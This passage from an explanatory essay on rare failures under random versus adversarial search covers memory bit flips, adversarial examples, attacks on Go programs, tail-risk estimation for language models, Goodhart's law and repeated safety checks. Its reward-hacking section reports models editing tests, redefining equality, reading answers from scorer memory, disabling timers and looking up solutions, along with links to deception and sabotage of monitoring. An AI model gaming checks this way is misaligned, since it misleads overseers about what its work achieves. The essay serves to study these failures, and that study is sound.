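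Kim and colleagues had proposed a defence that works more like choosing a hash function at random. Each time a row opens, the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability. If this probability is one in 1,000, the chance that a neighbour gets no refresh during 139,000 openings is 0.999^139,000, or about 10^−60. An attacker can choose which rows to open but cannot influence or predict the random refreshes, so the figure holds for any pattern of hammering.

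The refresh probability has to suit the hardware. If 4,800 openings are enough to flip a bit, the same defence fails about 0.8 percent of the time, and an attacker can try again. Raising the refresh probability to one in 35 brings the risk back to about 10^−60 but requires many more refreshes. Lin and colleagues recommend a different approach in the GPUThor paper, which is to count every row's openings exactly rather than rely on chance. Neither method helps computers that already have vulnerable chips. For servers with ECC memory, *Copy-on-Flip* offers a software defence against attackers who look for weak bits one at a time.

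The original calculation is still useful for cosmic rays, because one flipped bit doesn't make another flip in the same word more likely. VUSec advises people to keep using ECC because it is a reliability mechanism. On a computer that runs only trusted programs, engineers can reasonably rely on it for random faults, as long as they allow for broken chips and other causes that affect several bits at once. If strangers can run programs on the computer, engineers need a separate defence against Rowhammer.

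The same calculation can also help detect an attack. The server in the first example is expected to correct about one error every two weeks. If it corrects 100 in an hour, chance is not a believable explanation, and its owner should suspect a failing chip or a hammering program. Lin and colleagues suggest monitoring GPUs this way, but they found that the cards' count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising.

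## Neural networks on random inputs and on inputs found by search

A few chosen bit flips can ruin a neural network that tolerates random ones, and the same is true of changes to its input. An image classifier may recognise a panda in a photograph, and still recognise it after someone adds random noise, like the grain in a photo taken in poor light. Yet a much smaller, carefully chosen change, too faint for a person to notice, can make it answer "miniature poodle". An input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error is an *adversarial example*.

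Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in 2014, and many researchers found them surprising. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they should not be surprising. Classifiers make some mistakes on pictures with random noise added, and simple geometry then implies that other mistakes lie very close to the original picture.

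### How close the nearest error is

A computer can store a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). We can treat the list as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions and measure the distance between two pictures as we would between two points on a map. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and we add random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to all of them. The noise moves the picture a distance of about σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, which is about 39 here.

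Now suppose that all the classifier's errors lie beyond a flat boundary. Only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error, and the noise in that one direction is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nearly all of the 39 units of movement run parallel to the boundary and make no difference. If a fraction μ of noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the original picture is

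d = −σ × Φ^−1(μ),

where Φ^−1(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1 percent, that point is 2.33 standard deviations below the middle, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

Ford and colleagues worked this out for small images of 3,072 numbers, where typical noise has length 5.54. The table applies their formula to the larger image, as an illustration.

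| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 | 55 |

Making random errors 10,000 times rarer, from one in 100 to one in a million, only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover. A change of length 0.48 averages about 0.001 per number, compared with 0.1 for the noise. The classifier's gradient also gives the attacker a good guide to which small changes bring an error closer.

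Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several classifiers. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1 percent of the time, then used a gradient-guided search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. Noise added to the panda photograph produced "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time, which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, the search found one at 0.024. The formula therefore gives a rough scale but not a reliable minimum safe distance.

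The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ^−1(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, since any other shape puts errors at least as close. The theorem applies to the noisy copies and does not guarantee an error near the clean original.

Noise tests can still expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none reduced errors in noise. These defences had made the gradient less useful for finding errors without moving the errors any further from the original inputs. By early 2019 researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose reported robustness a third party had confirmed. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng,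 McLean and colleagues, 2024) still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs.

### Exponentially rarer, but only linearly harder

Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with extreme outcomes, suggests that this pattern is common. Imagine a company that buys N houses. Each has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault, independently of the others, and the company will go bankrupt if half of them are faulty. For a fault rate p and a larger fraction f, the chance that at least a fraction f of the houses are faulty is no more than e^(−N × J), where

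J = f × ln(f/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.5, J is about 0.51. If the company buys 100 houses, its chance of bankruptcy is at most 7 in 10^23. If it buys 200, the limit falls to 4 in 10^45, and the company might conclude that growth has made it more than a billion billion times safer.

Now suppose the sellers know which houses are faulty. To bankrupt the company, they have to sell it 50 faulty houses in the first case and 100 in the second. In general, the probability of a random disaster shrinks exponentially, like e^(−N × J), but the number of things an attacker must arrange grows only in proportion to N.

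In the noise example, the distance the attacker must cover grows even more slowly as the error rate falls. The logarithm of the error rate depends roughly on the square of that distance, so cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million triples the logarithm but only doubles the distance.

This argument covers how much an attacker has to control but not how hard it is to work out what to do. SHA-256 relies on the difficulty of working that out. The sellers' task is easy because they already know where the faults are, and an attacker with a classifier's gradient is in a similar position.

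### Testing at random and testing by search

Developers can also use search to find failures before anyone else does. Random testing takes many trials when failures are rare, because showing that a failure happens less than once in N trials requires at least N trials. A car company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to show that its software crashes less than once per 100 million miles.

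*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random and guided testing on two simulated tasks. In one, a program drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. In the other, a program had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

The researchers trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from the track or starting pose. The finished programs failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so this network learned from records of earlier versions, which had failed more often during training. The tester then drew many random starting conditions, ran the program only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed.

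Random testing needed a median of 1,000 attempts to find a driving failure, and guided testing needed five. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33. Across the programs tested, guided testing typically needed 198 times fewer attempts for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The guided humanoid search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

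A program that falls once in 110,000 attempts has a 76 percent chance of completing 30,000 random tests without falling. After 300,000 tests, roughly as many attempts as the humanoid program had made in training, that chance is still about 6.5 percent. Uesato and colleagues' guided tester chose only among starting conditions that could have come up at random, so their results did not depend on strange inputs.

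A guided tester finds a biased sample of failures, but we can correct for the bias if we know how the tester chose what to try. If it tries a certain pose 100 times as often as chance would, each fall from that pose should count as one hundredth of a fall. This technique, called *importance sampling*, gives an estimate of the failure rate that is right on average. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts with the humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

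The method depends on the finished program failing in much the same ways as its predecessors. If the finished program has developed a new weakness, the predictor may steer the tester away from it. A simpler method, which replayed the conditions that had caused failures during training, once found no failures because the humanoid program had learned to handle those poses, though it still fell from others.

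### Superhuman Go programs

The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, and they train against an opponent that is trying to beat them, so one might expect them to have few weaknesses left. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program entirely against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see its weights. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game too early, which worked 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

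The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a new adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and play as if the ring were safe when it was about to be captured. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several top programs.

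The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because its training searched for positions that KataGo in particular misjudges. KataGo's own training was also a search, but its opponent was a copy of itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the weakness, since a copy evaluates rings in the same way and is unlikely to try the attack.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, and later versions never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. The second defence was a program that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. The third replaced the usual type of network with a transformer, to test whether the usual type caused the weakness. The table gives results for programs that examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs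 to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. The defended programs had learned to handle the versions of the trap they had seen without learning the general rule.

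The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research institute FAR.AI, one adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65 percent of games when the network examined 4,096 positions per move, but in only 27 percent when it examined 65,536. Another won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program when that program examined 512 positions, and 4 percent when it examined 4,096.

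Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. A developer who wants protection from attacks that nobody has tried yet therefore has to carry out most of the search for them as well. These results cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024, and the researchers thought that faster ways of finding attacks, or different training methods, might eventually make a Go program robust.

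### Rare answers from language models

Rare failures in language models can matter even if nobody searches for them, because people send the models billions of queries a day. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million queries and receives a billion queries a day, we should expect 1,000 such answers daily. If the rate were one in a trillion, we should expect one about every three years.

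Ordinary safety tests can easily miss rates like these. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. When the researchers removed this randomness and took one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

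Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up too. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of the requests would have at least one false alarm. Olmo's result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from false alarms.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of each model to make it more likely to answer harmfully, much as Uesato and colleagues had learned from weaker versions of their programs. After correcting for the alteration, they matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

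### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

Importance sampling works only if the tester finds some failures to count. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predicted failures that had not yet occurred in testing. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. They could often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without waiting for the output to appear.

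They then looked at how the risk of the worst query grows with the number of queries. Write Q(n) for the probability that only one query in n exceeds. In their data, −ln Q(n) shrank by roughly the same factor each time n grew tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is one half:

| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Risk of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 in 100,000 |
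| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but could extrapolate from the results to predict failures at 100,000. Jones and colleagues did this by fitting a line to the ten riskiest test queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close, and about a third were too low.

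The forecasts can be sensitive to which ten queries happen to rank highest. The researchers also checked them only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that work even when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. They tried to estimate how often three very small language models, given random text, would choose a particular next *token* (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running each model on more than four billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simply counting how often the token appeared would usually have given zero.

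One of their methods records the network's internal activity just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It can therefore estimate a probability of one in a billion even if none of the real inputs produced the token.

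The method's weakness is its assumption that the two parts are independent. They are uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other. Engineers make the same assumption when they multiply the probabilities of separate memory errors. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave better estimates than the two-part method, and both did better than simple counting.

Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling would fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, so a tester would never see one. But anyone who understands the function can estimate the probability of that hash as one in 2^256 without finding such an input, by treating the output as random.

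In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searching for inputs often fails for the rarest tokens, giving an estimate of zero, and that assuming independence tends to make estimates too high. To estimate a token's probability, their method starts with a large set of internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one state in ten survives each round and the token appears after nine rounds, the estimate is one in 10^9.

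Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's older method could do better because it erred by overestimating. Parulekar and Liu's method relies on an approximate description of the network's normal internal activity, so the accuracy of its estimates is limited by the accuracy of that description.

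### When users choose the inputs

Jones and colleagues assume that test and real queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. People do search for inputs that defeat models' safeguards, and have often succeeded against models that refuse most harmful requests.

An estimate for random inputs still limits the risk if users' inputs are not too different from random ones. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely to come from users as from the reference distribution. If random inputs cause a failure with probability p, users' inputs cause one with probability at most k × p. This is the p/q bound for selection, with k in place of 1/q. For example, if p is one in a billion and k is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

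If a user deliberately sends one particular input, k can be so large that the limit is useless, as it would be with an attacker on Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte system. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10^140 possible 30-token inputs. If all are equally likely, k for such a user is also about 3 × 10^140.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, even when the user has no wish to cause harm. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would answer one of the original requests harmfully about 5 times in a trillion. For the riskiest rewording of that request, the estimate was 1.5 times in 1,000, or 300 million times higher.

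Picking the worst of 25 rewordings explains only a small part of this difference, because the worst can be at most 25 times as risky as the average. So the average rewording had a risk of at least 6 in 100,000, about 12 million times the estimate for the original wording. That estimate is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but even a large error in it would leave a wide gap. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk from people asking the same thing in their own words.

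An estimate for one exact query is more reliable, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. The user chooses the query but normally cannot control the model's random choice of words, which determines the answer. The user can still send the query again, so a developer needs the N × p bound, with a separate p for each query and a limit on how often anyone can send it.

Wu and Hilton suggest covering every input that users might choose by using a reference distribution broad enough to give each one some probability. They had in mind a model that behaves well until it detects that testing is over. If a single input always causes a failure, the total probability of failure is at least the probability of that input, so a low enough estimate would rule it out. In the 30-token example, the estimate would have to be accurate down to about one in 3 × 10^140, whereas the rarest outputs in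 their experiments had probabilities of about one in a billion.

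## Programs trained to pass tests

A programmer usually checks a program by running it on inputs whose correct answers are known. If the program passes every test, the programmer concludes that it is probably right, because a wrong program would be unlikely to pass them all. For example, if a wrong program has an even chance of passing each of 40 yes-or-no tests, independently of the others, it passes all 40 about once in a trillion times.

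Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose one in 10^6 programs from some source is right, and one in 10^12 is wrong but passes. Right programs always pass, so a program that passes is a million times more likely to be right than wrong. A blind search, which generates programs at random until one passes, doesn't change these odds. It takes about a million tries, but extra tries turn up right programs and lucky wrong ones in the same proportion.

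The odds that a passing program is right depend on how hard the task is. If only one program in 10^15 is right, then among the programs that pass, wrong ones outnumber right ones 1,000 to one. If no right program exists, every program that passes is wrong.

### How training changes the odds

Language models that write code are usually trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If training ends in a right program with probability r, and in a wrong program that passes the tests with probability w, a program that passes is right with probability r/(r + w). We can learn little about r and w from the figures of one in 10^6 and one in 10^12, because r and w depend on how easily training can reach each kind of program.

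Training can find some wrong programs very easily. If each test earns partial credit, it can find a program that memorises the 40 answers one at a time, just as a thief can open a lock that clicks at each correct digit. Another program might edit the test file so that the tests always pass. Adding 40 more tests would cut the chance of passing by luck to about one in 10^24, but the program that edits the file would pass all 80 just as easily.

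A very rare exploit can become a model's most common behavior during training. Suppose developers repeatedly collect a model's attempts, discard the failures and train the model to imitate the rest. Honest attempts pass half the time, and one attempt in a million uses an exploit that always passes. Each round doubles the ratio of exploits to honest attempts, so the two are about equally common after 20 rounds, and exploits are about 1,000 times more common after 30. If honest attempts passed 99 percent of the time, 30 rounds would raise the exploit's frequency only to about 1.35 in a million. Real training also improves the honest attempts, which slows the exploit's spread.

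### Early cases

A system is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Digital evolution makes random changes to programs or simulated creatures and keeps the ones that score best. One such system had to repair a faulty program for sorting lists, but the test checked only that the output was in order. It produced a program that returned an empty list, which is always in order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it full marks.

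*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, describes similar cases from machine learning. A simulated boat circled endlessly to collect bonus points instead of finishing its race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the ball. Neither system had any concept of what its designers wanted. The behaviours arose more or less by accident during training and were reinforced because they scored well.

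The score can also come from a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers to score higher on a smaller model, the large model's ratings of those answers rose at first and then fell, a pattern they called *overoptimization*.

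### Cheating by coding models

Recent language models often reward hack even though they can describe what the user wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what OpenAI's o3 model did when asked to write a fast program. The model wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the timer that measured its running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

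METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30 percent on a second set. On the second set, o3 could see all the code that calculated its score, which may have made exploits easier to find. METR noted that those tasks may also have been harder.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task. It planned to reward hack in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions, and in 16 of 20 again with "Please do not cheat" added. With an instruction to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, it planned to reward hack in 19 of 20 runs, but that increase may be chance.

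In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easier to measure by giving models tasks with no right answer. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the instructions implied 2. They also told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed must have cheated. This is the extreme case of the Bayes' rule calculation, where r is zero.

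OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of impossible tasks in large, multi-file projects, but only 2.9 percent of a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Several simple changes reduced cheating. The table shows results for tasks with two contradictory tests.

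| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, large projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | o3, large projects | 49% | 12% |

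The strictest instructions told the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Unlike "Please do not cheat," this gave them something acceptable to do when they could not pass honestly. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting them submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised their average success on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent and their cheating on impossible ones from 33 to 38 percent.

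Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to exploit tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that the company knew were exploitable. As Rogero recounts, learning to reward hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting* worked better. In this method, researchers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, so a model that exploits them is still following instructions.

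### Evidence from 2026

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, most of which had a published solution, and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files. The odds that a pass involved no cheating were therefore about 1.7 to one. Earlier audits had suggested that cheating was rare; one found it in only 3.4 percent of successful runs.

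A stern warning with a list of forbidden actions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. It also changed the kind of cheating, from searching the web to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

Difficulty matters in practice, as the calculation suggests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 hard tasks from large software projects, after removing every trace of the real solutions and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for an answer that wasn't there. They usually began with an honest attempt, then searched the project's history for a later fix when they got stuck. Such searches were rare on easy problems. Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not observe their training. Gui's definition of cheating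 is also broad, since it includes listing installed software, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons.

A comparison of two related models gives more direct evidence about training. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured an exploit rate of 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Its sibling DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 percent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations. One pair of models cannot establish how large the effect usually is.

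Once one system has found an exploit, others may not need to search for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents could see one another's work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Published hash collisions had a similar effect, because everyone else could reuse the result of one computationally intensive search.

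### How far cheating has fallen

The best models now cheat much less often. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a test in which agents carry out ordinary tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November.

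We cannot measure the improvement by comparing these figures with those from earlier tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on Thaman's benchmark, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had a rate of 76.1 percent on *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such rates. Studies also differ on whether more capable models cheat more.

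The causes are clearest where researchers changed one thing at a time, as Zhong and colleagues did with instructions, hidden tests and the option to stop. Rogero reports broad agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. Gray Swan compared finished models, so its results cannot show which changes in training helped.

### Why extreme scores can mislead

*Goodhart's law* is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. To see when this happens, write a candidate's score as

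U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the error in the score. Selecting for a high U tends to select for both a high V and a high X. Which one dominates depends on the *tails* of their distributions, which describe how quickly extreme values become rare.

Suppose V and X are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Two fairly unusual numbers are much more likely than one extremely unusual number, so a high score is typically about half value and half error, as in the leaderboard example. Stricter selection therefore still yields better candidates.

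Now suppose one candidate in a million has an exploit that adds 20 points to its score without changing its true value. In the table, V and X otherwise have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Score must exceed | Survivors that use the exploit | Average true value of survivors | Average if there were no exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 8% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.03 | 4.1 |

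Moderate selection works almost as well as it would without the exploit. At a threshold of 8, nearly all the gain disappears, because one candidate in a million has the exploit, but only about 8 in a billion ordinary candidates score that high. Selection at this threshold keeps about one candidate in a million, so the bound p/q is close to 1.

The exploit is a simple version of a *heavy tail*, in which the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result for cases where true value and error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value returns to what it was before any selection as the required score rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value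 keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues also examined a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this by the *KL divergence*, which is small when the outputs of the original and trained models are hard to tell apart. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a billion times, the trained model gives it once in 1,000 times, and almost nothing else changes. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, but if a scoring error gives that answer a million points, the average score rises by 1,000. When the error is heavy-tailed, some answers are always extreme enough for this to work, so a model can get an enormous average score with almost no penalty and no improvement in true value.

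### When optimization makes things worse

Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value can cancel the benefit of selection, but it does not push the average true value below where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful.

Raising the required score can do harm when large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example with a heavy-tailed error that is usually largest when the true value is near its minimum of zero. In one version, doubling an already high required score cuts the average true value to about a quarter of what it was.

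Thin tails do not rule this out. For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that true value changes with the score at a rate of

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. They assume that value varies more than error, which makes the rate positive. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the rate is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a loss of a quarter of a point in true value.

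This may explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found. When Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, the scores looked mostly thin-tailed, and a guided search for high-scoring text found no enormous scores. They suggest that overoptimization happens because the errors are not independent of true value. Their search did not cover all possible text, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

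In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or know in advance when optimization will become harmful. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and call for a limit on optimization.

They are right that developers cannot find the turning point from a rising score alone. But not knowing how heavy the tail is gives only weak evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited, whereas real training stops. Developers can also look for the turning point by having people carefully check a sample of the model's work, but only as long as people can tell good work from bad. METR expects this judgment to become harder as models improve.

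A test that a program can only pass or fail has no extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward prevents the catastrophic failure they describe. Ordinary reward hacking can still occur, because r/(r + w) can be low even when no score can exceed 100 percent. When scores have no limit, an implausibly high one can be a useful warning. METR found many of o3's exploits by examining such scores, including the score of the program that appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

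### When training finds the intended solution

Despite these cases, training usually produces programs that do what their tests are meant to check. Even o3 reward hacked in fewer than one in 100 runs on METR's larger set of tasks, and people rely on AI-written code every day. Programs therefore don't always use an exploit when one exists.

The evidence suggests that honest solutions are more likely when the task is within the model's ability, since models often start looking for shortcuts when they get stuck. They are also more likely when the exploit is hard to reach, which is why hiding the tests helps, and when it scores no better than honest work, because training then does not favour it. If the model starts out writing honest solutions far more often than exploits, and both pass equally often, training it to imitate its successes will preserve that ratio.

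These conditions also matter outside reinforcement learning. Rogero describes image classifiers that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. That shortcut was easy to learn and improved the classifiers' scores on scans from familiar hospitals, but they did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

New tests can restore much of the evidence that training has weakened. Suppose the odds that a program is honest are 1.7 to one, as they were after a pass in Kouremetis's study. Someone then writes ten new yes-or-no tests, and a program that exploited the old tests can only guess the answers. Such a program would pass all ten once in 1,024 tries, so if the program being tested passes them all, the odds that it is honest rise to about 1,700 to one. This argument from improbability is sound if the program has no access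 to the new answers and nobody has used the new tests to train or choose it.

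## Retraining until a model passes its safety check

AI companies test new models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. If a check catches 90 percent of bad models, a bad model would need luck to pass on a single attempt. But a company whose model fails can train another and test again, and each attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass.

Suppose a training method produces either only good models or only bad ones, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Good models always pass the check, and bad models pass one time in ten. Of 100 companies, 50 have a good method and 50 have a bad one. On the first attempt, all 50 good models pass, and so do about five bad ones. A model that passes has a 5/55 chance of being bad, or about 9 percent.

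The other 45 companies retrain. Every new model they produce is bad, but each has a one-in-ten chance of passing, so each company gets a pass after ten more attempts on average. Eventually all 100 companies announce a pass, and 50 of their models are bad. A customer who hears only about the final pass learns nothing from it, because every company would have announced one. The chance that the model is bad is still 50 percent, the same as before the check.

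If the companies give up after N attempts, a bad method still produces a pass with probability 1 − 0.9^N. If a model passes within five attempts, there is a 29 percent chance that it is bad. If it passes within twenty, the chance is 47 percent.

### Reporting the number of attempts

Passing the check becomes evidence again if companies report how many attempts they made. In the example, 55 companies would report a single attempt, and five of their models would be bad. The other 45 would report more than one, and all their models would be bad, because a good method never fails the check.

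Real checks also fail some good models. If good models pass 90 percent of the time and bad ones still pass 10 percent of the time, the odds that the method is bad are 9^(k−2) to one when the first pass comes on attempt k:

| Attempt that first passed | Chance that the model is bad |
|---|---|
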